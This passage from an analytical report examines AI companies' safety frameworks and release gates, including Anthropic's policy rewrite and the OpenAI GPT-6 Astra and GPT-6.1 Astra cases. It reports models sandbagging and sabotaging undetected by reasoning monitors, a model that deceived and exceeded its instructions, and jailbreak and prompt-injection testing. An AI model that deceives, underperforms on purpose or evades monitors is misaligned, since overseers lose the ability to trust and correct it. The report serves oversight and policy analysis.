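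The table explains why a firm would release its model, but it doesn't show that releasing is better for the world. The expected harm to each firm is 3 when B releases alone and 6 when both release, so by holding, A loses money but halves the harm. Anthropic's claim that a lone pause could leave the world less safe depends on a further assumption, that a careful firm at the frontier makes everybody's models safer. If A's research reduced the harm from each model from 3 to below 1.5, two releases would do less harm than B's release alone. The argument therefore depends on whether Anthropic's presence at the frontier has an effect that large, which nobody has measured.

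Anthropic also argued that ambiguous thresholds had undermined the old policy, because it could seldom prove to governments and competitors that a model had crossed one. US policy had meanwhile moved towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the safeguards Anthropic had in mind for later levels might also be impossible for one company to implement alone. It cited the research organisation RAND, which had judged that security able to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. A company bound by such a requirement might have to stop for years, even if no competitor were reckless.

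Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change partly by arguing that the old promise created perverse incentives. A milder rule could produce more honest risk assessments, because the company would lose less by finding danger. But a company can also weaken those incentives while keeping the gate, for instance by having people outside the business decide whether a model is dangerous.

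### The objections

Williams and Freund of GovAI narrowly sided with Anthropic. They think it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. But they think the overall effect of the change depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react.

Zvi Mowshowitz was much more critical, writing in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new version broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. For example, someone who took a job at Anthropic because it had promised to stop if necessary can't get back the years they spent there.

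Anthropic's defenders have a partly convincing reply, which is that the company always called the policy a living document, published the procedure for changing it, and warned in a footnote that it might lower its safeguards if a competitor was reckless. An employee who read all of this had no guarantee that the promise would last. But because the footnote set a condition, a reader could reasonably have expected the promise to last until a competitor without equivalent safeguards passed a threshold or was about to. In version 3.4, Anthropic writes that the situation it fears, in which careful developers pause and careless ones continue, "has not yet arisen". It therefore gave up the general promise without relying on the exception it had written for that situation.

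A better defence of the timing is that Anthropic changed the rule before reaching the higher levels, when it could explain the change calmly and people could still object. A company that waited until a finished model was ready for sale would have a much stronger motive to find the old rule unreasonable.

The discussion on AI safety forums extended to other companies' commitments. A companion post, also titled *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the subject closely believe that Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider AI companies' safety commitments worthless. It also raises the question of why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't. Anthropic credits its first policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months, and eventually 11 other companies had them. If Anthropic's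 example had that influence, some companies may also follow it in withdrawing commitments.

There is little evidence so far that Anthropic's change led other companies to change their frameworks. OpenAI adopted its competitor clause ten months before Anthropic's change. Google DeepMind and Meta both revised their frameworks in April 2026, but nothing public shows that they did so because of Anthropic.

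The framework gives Anthropic more freedom than the companion post's summary of the change suggests. The post says Anthropic is no longer committed to withholding potentially unsafe models if someone else releases one first, but the framework doesn't require a competitor to have released anything. The promise to delay while in the lead lapses if a competitor will "soon develop" a comparable model, and it never applies if Anthropic lacks clear evidence either way.

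### The threshold Anthropic met in November 2026

Within nine months of the rewrite, Anthropic reported that it had met the threshold for automated AI research, on which the remaining promises to delay depend. Anthropic can meet this threshold if automation helps to double the pace of AI progress.

In August, the company still judged that the threshold had not been met, though SiliconANGLE noted that the company was less confident than before. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 2 November the company amended the prospectus for its planned stock market listing to warn that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. It also admitted that in the past it had noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards.

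Three days later, METR published a review based on the unredacted August report. METR calculated from Anthropic's figures that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97, just short of the required 2. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against that view.

On 10 November, Anthropic amended the prospectus again to report that it had determined the threshold was met. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had said that Anthropic didn't think that model met the threshold but was uncertain.

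A determination based on expectations is valid under version 3.4, which counts a doubling that Anthropic can "observe or expect". The table lists the consequences of such a determination under the policy's text.

| Duty in version 3.4 | What sets it off | Did the November determination set it off? |
|---|---|---|
| Discuss in a Risk Report whether the threshold has been crossed | Every Risk Report | Yes, in the next one, due by February 2027 |
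| Carry out the planned measures for automated AI research | Meeting the threshold | Yes, but mostly as public goals |
| Publish a separate risk analysis within 30 days | Finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than any already analysed in public | No, unless Anthropic makes that finding about an actual model |
| Obtain an outside review | A significantly redacted Risk Report that covers a "highly capable" model | Not yet, and perhaps not with the next report |
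| Delay while in the lead | A highly capable model, present or imminent, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Almost certainly not |
| Match careful competitors or delay | Strong evidence that all relevant competitors are careful | Almost certainly not |
| Get the approval of the board and the trust | A Risk Report in which marginal risk plays a major role | Only if Anthropic uses that argument |

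The planned measures are substantial. They include ambitious security research, systematic tests of whether Claude behaves as intended, and records of all critical AI development, which AI systems would search for signs of trouble. But Anthropic describes its roadmap goals as "not hard commitments", and none requires it to hold back a model until the work is finished. It had also completed some of the work before November. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that on 6 October, nearly three months ahead of schedule, Anthropic finished building an automated system for finding jailbreaks, which it had tested against its bug bounties.

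Anthropic is strictly required to get outside review only when a Risk Report covers a model that it concludes has crossed the threshold. But the threshold can be met by a change in the pace of progress, which is not a property of any particular model. If the company expects the doubling to come from future models, its next report might not cover any model that has crossed the threshold, and the requirement would not apply.

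The report would also have to be significantly redacted, meaning that readers of the public version couldn't meaningfully judge whether they agreed with its conclusions. This condition might well be met, since according to Zinner, Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from passing on the forecasts for future models, the kind of evidence the November determination rests on.

Anthropic may get a review even when its policy doesn't require one, as it did when METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in the February Risk Report. METR also reviewed that section of the August report. The trust can ask for a review too. But reviewers receive a Risk Report up to a week after the board does and then have 30 days to comment, so even a required review wouldn't delay a release.

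The promise to delay while in the lead covers a highly capable model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", so it could apply even though the determination was about future models. If Anthropic expects to develop one of them soon, it meets half of the condition. It would also need clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop such a model, and its own prospectus suggests it lacks that evidence. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists among its main conclusions that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Anthropic would have little reason to fear that if it had clear evidence of a safe lead.

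The promise to match careful competitors fails for lack of evidence. Anthropic would need strong evidence about every competitor close to the threshold, and OpenAI had spent the late summer rewriting its framework after its model broke into another company's systems.

The old policy, version 2.2, also had a threshold for dramatic acceleration that covered "projected" as well as observed increases, but it used growth in effective compute as the measure. Anthropic estimated that effective compute for the leading models had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, so two years' progress in one would mean growth of about 1,000-fold (35² is 1,225). A model that reached this threshold required, at a minimum, security against theft by states and a written case that the company had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels. If Anthropic had made the same finding under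 version 2.2, it could not have trained or deployed such a model until it met those requirements, unless it had used the competitor footnote or amended the policy.

This episode gives some support to Karnofsky's argument about incentives. Anthropic declared the threshold met on the basis of a forecast, without waiting for proof, and it may have found this easier because the declaration had so few consequences for it. But the declaration appeared in a document for investors, and the legal risk of misleading them could explain the candour just as well. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, and Version 3.4 doesn't require one before the next Risk Report.

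When a threshold concerns pace but the resulting duties apply to models, a company can acknowledge that the threshold has been crossed and still have no model to which those duties apply. A drafter could fix this with one sentence: "From the date of the determination, the company treats its most capable model in use, and every later model at least as capable, as having crossed the threshold."

Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models twenty days after the determination, Eadicicco reported. The duties that the threshold triggered under version 3.4 did not require the pause, because outside Appendix A the company promises only to consider one.

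According to *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic wrote in its 2 November filing that it was considering a further revision of the policy to keep the development of frontier models under human control. On 2 December, Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as current. Any stricter duties it now adds for automated research will come after the threshold was met, when it knows much better how burdensome they would be.

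## What happened when gates were applied

AI companies have held back several models because of safety concerns, but in at least two early cases they released models before safety checks were finished or with very little time for them. For each case, this section considers which condition applied, who decided, how long the company held the model, what allowed its release, and what outsiders could check. It leaves out government-ordered withdrawals because the company didn't make those decisions.

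### Two early cases

In 2022, Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve major uses of OpenAI's new models. Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 with some Bing users in India before the board had approved it. The public found out in June 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, described the test to The New York Times. Microsoft first denied that the test had involved GPT-4, then confirmed that it had. The rule was clear enough, but a company faces few consequences for a breach that stays secret for more than a year.

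OpenAI kept its rule about "medium" scores when it released GPT-4o in May 2024, but it rushed the testing. Employees told The Washington Post that the company had squeezed the safety tests into about a week to meet a launch date, and had planned the launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI said that it hadn't cut corners. It later published an overall score of medium, which met the condition, but a score from a test shortened to fit a launch date is weaker evidence than the same score from a thorough test.

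### A week of extra tests for Claude 3.7 Sonnet

In mid-February 2025, senior members of Anthropic's safety team warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was due out within days, might help people make biological weapons. Amodei was also closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $60 billion, according to a profile of him in Bloomberg Businessweek.

The condition was the ASL-3 threshold for biological weapons in Anthropic's policy. A model below it might give instructions for a biological weapon, but they would be unreliable and no more detailed than those a search engine could find.

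The team that tests Anthropic's models for dangerous abilities was at a security conference in Santa Cruz, California, and worked from a hotel room with outside biosecurity experts who were also attending. Amodei joined by video. Staff offered to work through the night and finish within 72 hours, but Amodei told them to take longer because they wouldn't do a good job that way. After almost a week, the staff concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it a little later than planned.

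Amodei called the delay "painful". He turned down a quicker answer, which is reasonable evidence that he takes such warnings seriously. It is weaker evidence about the gate, because the delay was short and the tests came out in the company's favour. The episode therefore didn't show what Anthropic would have done if a finished product had produced a bad result. The public learned of the delay later, from a magazine that relied largely on Anthropic's account.

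The warning also came worryingly close to launch. If the safety team had become concerned a week or two later, customers would already have been using the model. Anthropic's policy required tests well before launch to prevent this.

### Precautionary safeguards for Claude Opus 4

Three months later, Anthropic handled the same threshold differently with Claude Opus 4. It had ruled out that any earlier model crossed the threshold but could not do so for Opus 4, although it had not established that the model crossed it. It applied the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution and released the model on 22 May 2025.

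This time Anthropic passed the gate by adding safeguards, whereas Claude 3.7 Sonnet had passed because of a reassuring test result. Anthropic could add the safeguards without announcing a delay because it had started early. Bloomberg Businessweek reported that the company expected to reach ASL-3 soon and was already strengthening its protections.

Any customer could try to get past the misuse classifiers and report the result. But outsiders couldn't check the security around the model's weights, the part of the standard that Anthropic had narrowed eight days before the release.

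### GPT-6 Astra: from warning to release

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra is the best-documented use of a gate so far. It began on 7 August 2026, when the company said it "cannot rule out" critical cyberattack abilities in the model. In *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, Axios suggested that this could be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing work on its own model because of such concerns. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily.

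| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the Hugging Face break-in | Paused some of its frontier training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks, then resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls |
| 7 August | Announced that Astra might be at the Critical level, expanded its tests and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run that it had held back for longer |
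| 1 September | Designated Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards good enough for release |
| 3 September | Released Astra, first to a limited set of organisations |
| 9 September | Revised its published account of the alignment tests |

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal.

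OpenAI began with ExploitBench, a benchmark that tests whether a model can build attacks from known flaws. Astra scored 100%, but it might have seen some of the answers during training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. On this test, Astra took control of the target far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did and used much less text. It also found and used two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI began reporting to the software's maintainers.

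Experts then tried Astra on harder targets. It built an attack on a well-defended browser that broke out of its protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web page. In a well-defended operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

These results are alarming, but they don't by themselves show that Astra met the first condition, which refers to "many" critical systems. OpenAI described expert attacks on a browser and an operating system, and had to judge whether Astra could do the same to other critical systems. It concluded that Astra could and accepted the stricter classification, though a less cautious company might have called the evidence incomplete.

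Because OpenAI slowed the work in August, while it was still unsure, Astra came under stricter restrictions 25 days before the designation.

It's harder to tell how much the gate delayed the release. Astra came out 27 days after the August warning, but OpenAI had not announced a launch date before then, and some of the safety work would have taken time anyway. OpenAI wrote only that it had delayed "parts of Astra's development and release".

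The holds on training had several causes. The two-week pause was a response to the Hugging Face break-in, which did not involve Astra. OpenAI kept larger runs on hold for longer while it raised its security standard for the training environment. These runs used reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks. The largest run restarted four days before OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, while some smaller experiments were still on hold on 1 September. OpenAI therefore resumed its most important development work before it released Astra and before the public knew that the model had crossed the threshold.

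### The safeguards that opened the gate

On 1 September, OpenAI announced that it had classified Astra as Critical and that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The same post set out the safeguards that a model at this level needs, so nobody outside OpenAI could comment on the requirements before the company decided that it had met them.

The requirements cover two ways Astra could cause a disaster. Criminals or hostile states could use it to attack critical systems, so the safeguards had to "robustly prevent" this. Astra could also launch an attack that nobody had asked for, so OpenAI wanted a very high standard of alignment, backed by monitoring that could quickly detect and contain unauthorised actions. In the post, OpenAI did not set a pass mark for any of these requirements.

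In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell by almost four-fifths, from 41% to 8.5%.

That is a large improvement, but a determined attacker can keep trying. If each of ten attempts had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one worked would be:

1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 59%

With the older model it would be more than 99%. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that resists a trick once will often resist it again, and a run of suspicious requests should set off other protections. Even so, a refusal rate for single requests can't show how safe a model is against someone who keeps trying. OpenAI also ran a harder test, in which an attacker could adapt over many attempts and the model passed only if it resisted them all. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports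 that Astra did better than earlier models on this test too.

Comparisons with older models can also make a new one look better than it is. OpenAI acknowledges in the system card that it built its fixed set of jailbreaks by attacking earlier models, so it expected those models to score badly. If it built the set behind the 59% figure in the same way, the gap between the two models overstates the improvement. OpenAI partly addressed this problem in the fixed set by taking half the prompts from an automated attacker it had not used in Astra's training.

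Refusals are the first safeguard. Classifiers also check for misuse, and accounts that look risky get a model that refuses a wider range of requests. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. OpenAI expected these restrictions to hinder some legitimate security researchers and accepted that for the launch.

For unauthorised actions, OpenAI relied mainly on tests of how Astra behaves when it meets an obstacle. In the honeypot tests, Astra never went for the planted targets. OpenAI also examined what the model did after an automatic reviewer rejected one of its actions. Astra could stop, look for a safer method, try much the same thing again, or exploit a badly configured system to get round the reviewer. It never tried to get round the reviewer. Astra also resisted 99.79% of attacks that hid malicious instructions in web pages and documents, up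 from 96.23%.

The second layer was a set of classifiers that monitor the model's reasoning and actions, and block any actions that look unauthorised. OpenAI applied them to all external use in which Astra operates tools, and said this took significant computing power. A ChatGPT user might have to review a suspicious action before the model continues. For software that connects to Astra directly, the task stops.

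### What OpenAI disclosed on release day

OpenAI released Astra two days after judging the safeguards sufficient, and disclosed then that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor. The company had just named monitoring as a requirement, but its 1 September post had not mentioned this difficulty.

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they act, and monitors check that text for signs of misbehavior. OpenAI found that Astra had more control than GPT-5.6 Sol over what it wrote in its reasoning and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told Astra to underperform on an evaluation, it could do so without the monitors detecting it. It could also sometimes carry out sabotage undetected.

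OpenAI had reasons to go ahead anyway. The failures appeared mostly when testers instructed the model to evade monitoring, and in other tests Astra broke security rules less often than its predecessor. OpenAI also saw no evidence that Astra could hide reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, the company said the model still seemed to struggle to conceal the reasoning it needs for complex tasks. But OpenAI called the decline serious, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that the company would have to get better at monitoring such models, perhaps by also looking at activity inside them.

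Astra's ability to underperform unnoticed matters little for its cyber rating, because OpenAI had already rated it at the highest level. It matters more for any finding that Astra was below some other threshold.

Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the alignment section of the system card. It explained which tests it had built after training the model and how the honeypot test related to that training. It also added a warning that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". OpenAI deserves credit for the correction, but it came after customers had started using Astra.

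OpenAI's case for releasing Astra was therefore stronger on misuse than on unauthorised actions. OpenAI had several layers of protection against misuse and limited access to the most dangerous functions. For unauthorised actions, it relied on good test results and a monitor, but the model may have recognised that it was being tested and could sometimes evade the monitor.

Outsiders could check more in this case than in any earlier one. The contents of OpenAI's system card include alignment evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, and the institute also evaluated how easily Astra could be monitored. Customers could attack the finished product themselves. But outsiders couldn't check whether the safeguards met OpenAI's standard, because the company had described it only in words like "sufficiently". OpenAI also didn't name a decision-maker in either the 1 September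 post or the release-day overview.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and the unpublished bar

On 28 September, 25 days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. OpenAI confirmed the decision only after The Wall Street Journal had reported it, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

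Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra had shown high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) noted that people had expected the model to be much better at working without human help. That improvement made these faults more dangerous, because a model that works alone for longer has more chances to exceed its instructions and its user has fewer chances to notice.

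AP's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) described a delay, while Gangwar and Ray reported that OpenAI had dropped the release. Dropping the release would be stronger evidence that the gate binds, since a company that delays a model still expects to sell it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has no threshold for deception or for exceeding instructions. The closest published requirement is the "very high standard for alignment" that OpenAI had set on 1 September for models with Astra's cyberattack abilities. GPT-6.1 Astra presumably had similar abilities, so this may well be the standard it failed to meet. But OpenAI had not given a score, a maximum rate of deception or any other measure that would have let a reader predict the decision.

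Outside experts ran into this problem the next day. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but pointed out that OpenAI had not publicly defined staying within scope and authorisation. He wanted independent oversight and a way to find out how the company makes such choices. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found the debate odd, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He added that the information released so far didn't show how likely this model was to cause harm.

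OpenAI could also hold this model back at fairly low commercial cost. It was already selling GPT-6 Astra and had released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before. A company with no other competitive product would be under much more pressure to conclude that the model had passed. Still, OpenAI gave up a launch only weeks away because of how the model behaved, when it could have relied on its monitors to catch the bad behaviour.

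OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, 50 days after it confirmed the decision on GPT-6.1. The new model was no less dangerous in the categories the framework covers. OpenAI rated it Critical for cyberattacks and High for biological and chemical weapons, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). If alignment was the obstacle in September, the model's behaviour or OpenAI's view of it must have changed.

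OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section titled "Blocker Deception", so the company examined at least one form of deception in the new model. To tell whether OpenAI had fixed the fault, an outsider would need the pass mark and both models' scores on the same version of the same tests. The version matters because a change to a test can raise a model's score, and OpenAI had updated some of its alignment tests on 22 September, six days before it confirmed that it was dropping GPT-6.1.

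Barez also pointed out that a developer can train a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem without removing the cause, so he wanted evidence that an improvement holds beyond those tests. This matters especially when a company replaces a failed model within weeks, because the failed tests are the obvious thing for its engineers to work on.

### Anthropic's pause on general release

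On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models", which had delayed some launches. The company did so because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", as Johnson quotes Amodei. The pause would last until Anthropic had improved the classifiers.

In the same essay, Amodei announced a separate delay to pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the delay did not affect Anthropic's models already on sale.

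| | Pause on general release | Delay to pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| What stopped | Public launches of new frontier models | The start of training for the next model |
| Reason | Misuse classifiers were not good enough | To improve alignment and the security of the model's weights |
| Started | Before 30 November; Amodei gave no date in the passage | November, when training was due to begin |
| Ends | When Anthropic is satisfied with the classifiers | January at the earliest, or later if Anthropic is dissatisfied with its progress |
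| Is it a no-deploy gate? | Yes, though with a vague condition | No |

The six-week delay applies to a model that Anthropic had not begun to train, and the pause on releases has no end date. Some news reports merged the two. Johnson wrote that Anthropic had delayed a model's public release, giving researchers six more weeks to strengthen its safeguards. Nolan (2026) describes a delay in training, but under the headline *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. A reader of either could conclude that Anthropic had held back a finished model for six weeks and would sell it in January.

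The condition for ending the pause on releases concerns a safeguard that engineers can measure by counting how many dangerous requests get past a classifier. But Amodei gave no figure for the standard, and he didn't name the kinds of misuse or the launches affected. Outsiders would not be able to tell if Anthropic lowered its standard.

Anthropic's policy didn't require the pause, so the company can end it without breaking a rule. The same was true of its decision to withhold Mythos Preview in April. Amodei presented both halts as signs of the company's commitment to safety, and they show some willingness to make sacrifices. Anthropic postponed launches and was moving more than 100 technical employees from building models to safety and security work, after earlier moving dozens.

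Investors didn't seem to mind the pause. Anthropic had been listed for only eleven days, and its shares rose by roughly 7% when trading opened after the announcement, Nolan reports. If investors reward a pause, then *H*, the company's loss from holding back a model, is smaller than executives might fear. But one morning's trading is weak evidence, because the essay contained several other announcements and rumours about an Anthropic breakthrough in codebreaking had circulated that weekend. Shareholders may also feel differently if a competitor launches a better model while the pause continues.

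Outsiders may eventually be able to check more. Johnson reports that Anthropic has brought in evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture with "employee-like access" to its models. They could test whether the classifiers are inadequate now, and whether they have improved by the time Anthropic resumes its releases. The public would benefit only if the evaluators were free to publish what they find.

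### How the cases compare

| Case | Condition | Who decided | How long the company held the model | What opened the gate | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in India, 2022 | Approval by a joint safety board | Microsoft went ahead without the board | It didn't | Nothing; Microsoft bypassed it | Nothing until 2024 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | A score of "medium" or below | OpenAI's leadership | No known hold | A passing score from hurried tests | The score, published later |
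| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | The ASL-3 threshold for biological weapons | Amodei set the pace of the tests | Probably about a week or less | Tests that found less danger than feared | Little beyond the company's account |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | The same threshold, which Anthropic could not rule out | Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, under its policy | No announced hold | Stronger safeguards | The classifiers, but not the security of the weights |
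| GPT-6 Astra, August–September 2026 | The Critical threshold for cyberattacks | Not named; the chief executive or a designee, under the framework | 27 days from warning to release | OpenAI's judgement that the safeguards were sufficient | Test results, some outside evaluations and the released product |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | An unpublished standard for deception and staying within instructions | Not named | Dropped; a successor came out after 50 days | It stayed shut for this model | A general description of the faults |
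| Anthropic's pause, November 2026 | Misuse classifiers good enough for more capable models | Anthropic; Amodei announced it | Still in force at the end of November | Still shut | The announcement |

Companies held models back in four of these seven cases, and in at least two of the four they postponed or abandoned a planned launch. OpenAI's decision to drop GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence that safety frameworks are more than publicity.

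But the written conditions explain only some of these decisions. Only Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-6 Astra were held because of a capability threshold that the company had defined in advance, and both came out within weeks of the first warning. OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic paused its releases, because the models or safeguards fell short of standards that neither company had published in a measurable form. An outsider could not have predicted either decision from the frameworks, or called a release a breach of them.

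The public also learned about four of the seven cases through the press. A former employee revealed the test in India, staff described the hurried testing of GPT-4o, a magazine profile described the Claude 3.7 Sonnet case, and a newspaper was first to report on GPT-6.1 Astra. Companies chose to announce the other three before anyone else did.

When a company next withholds a model, it could make the decision much easier to check by publishing, on the day it decides, which test the model failed, its score and the score it needed. Publishing this would reveal few secrets, since the model isn't on sale. When a successor appears, outsiders could then see whether the successor passed the same test or the company changed the standard.

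## Enforcement from inside the company

Where no public body enforces a gate, a company has a selfish reason to keep it only if the chance of exposure (*p*) times the resulting loss (*B*) exceeds the gain from releasing the model now (*H*).

Take a hypothetical firm that earns $50 billion a year. It has a finished model that its gate would hold back for six weeks, and 5% of its revenue in those weeks depends on the release. The gain from breaking the gate is:

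$50 billion × 6/52 × 5% ≈ $0.29 billion

The less likely exposure is, the more it has to cost.

| Chance of exposure | Cost of exposure needed to deter a breach | Share of a year's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $0.29 billion | 0.6% |
| 50% | $0.58 billion | 1.2% |
| 10% | $2.9 billion | 5.8% |
| 2% | $14.4 billion | 29% |

Investors could most easily impose a penalty of $2.9 billion. If the firm is worth $1 trillion, a 0.3% fall in its share price costs shareholders $3 billion. Customers would have to cut their spending by about 6% of the firm's annual revenue to do the same damage. Staff would find it harder, because almost 580 of them would have to resign if each resignation costs the firm $5 million. A critical report by a reviewer costs the firm nothing until one of these groups reacts to it.

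The gain from a breach and the penalty needed to deter it both grow quickly with the length of the hold. If the model had to wait six months and 20% of revenue depended on it, the gain from a breach would be $5 billion, and at a 10% chance of exposure the penalty would have to equal a whole year's revenue. Private pressure might therefore be enough to enforce a short delay for more testing, but not the long delay needed when nobody knows how to make a model safe.

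### Directors, auditors and staff

Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust have more information than any outsider. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, the trust gets regular briefings on training, tests and safeguards, as well as the Risk Reports. The board can dismiss the chief executive, which is the heaviest penalty available inside the company. But directors depend on the executives for most of their information, and in the best-known cases of models being withheld, no company credited its directors with the decision.

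Internal auditors could give directors a second source of information. In older industries, they report to the board on whether staff follow the company's rules. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies on whether their frameworks involve internal audit, and seven got 0%. Some of those seven may have good auditors whom their frameworks don't mention, but they haven't promised to let the auditors examine a release decision.

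Anthropic promises a regular internal review of how it carries out its policy, but does not say who will conduct it or whether it will publish the results. Outsiders would have struggled to spot the lapses that its 2024 review found. Anthropic judged that none of them made its models much less safe, and concluded that it should track its compliance better and that its policies needed more flexibility. The policies may well have needed more flexibility, but a company that reviews itself can always blame the rule for a lapse.

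Ordinary staff are the most likely to see a breach as it happens. At Anthropic, they can report one anonymously or under their own names. They can choose between the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who doesn't answer to that officer. The company must investigate, keep a record and update the board every quarter. It must also promptly tell the board about any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk. Under a revision that Anthropic published in March 2026, employees can also ask informally whether something might break the policy.

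At least 200 employees also receive the full Risk Report, so they can compare it with the version the public gets. If each of them had an independent 1% chance of reporting a misleading omission, the chance of at least one report would be:

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87%

Colleagues share loyalties and fears, so their choices won't be independent and the true figure is probably lower. Reports also go to the company first. Anthropic "may" tell the public about a serious breach it has confirmed, but doesn't have to. A board member must receive any report about the Responsible Scaling Officer, but version 3.4 has no such rule for reports about the chief executive, who shares the release decision.

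Anthropic promises to protect people from retaliation for reporting, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. Without whistleblower law, an employee would struggle to enforce the first promise against an employer that controls their pay and promotion. The second may matter more, because the public has learned about breaches and rushed tests mainly from people who talked to newspapers, as with Microsoft's early test of GPT-4 in India.

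### Reviewers from outside

About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to check whether it followed the main procedures in its policy. The reviewer could check whether executives received the internal comments before they approved a Risk Report, but does not assess whether they were right to approve it, because the policy limits the review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The policy doesn't require Anthropic to publish the findings. This kind of review suits rules about deadlines, signatures and records, so a drafter who wants it to catch a bad release has to write as much of the gate as possible in the form of such rules.

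Outside reviewers of a Risk Report examine its substance. Anthropic's policy excludes from this role organisations with a financial interest in the company, reviewers with close personal relationships with its staff, and teams whose success depends entirely on continued work for Anthropic and similar companies.

METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 report shows how useful this can be. Anthropic had argued, partly from a survey of how its staff used Claude Opus 4.6, that there was very little risk of the model causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR found the survey's sample too small and its questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, but still agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own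 tests.

METR could also draw on private material from an earlier review. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, this included a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that Anthropic had removed from a public report. Few outsiders could have caught these problems without such help from Anthropic.

The review came out on 8 May, more than ten weeks after the report. Anthropic planned to correct the public version, but the model was already on sale, and the reviewers had no power to suspend it. If they had reached the opposite conclusion about the risk, customers would have been using a dangerous model in the meantime. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing outside reviews before the board and the trust consider a report. This would help if the release also had to wait for the board.

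In the public version of its August report, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic wrote in the private version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", although it thought its central estimate of just under 2 was more likely too high than too low. The company's own threshold was a doubling of the pace of progress, so the public version left out an important doubt. METR still agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low.

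### Embedded evaluators

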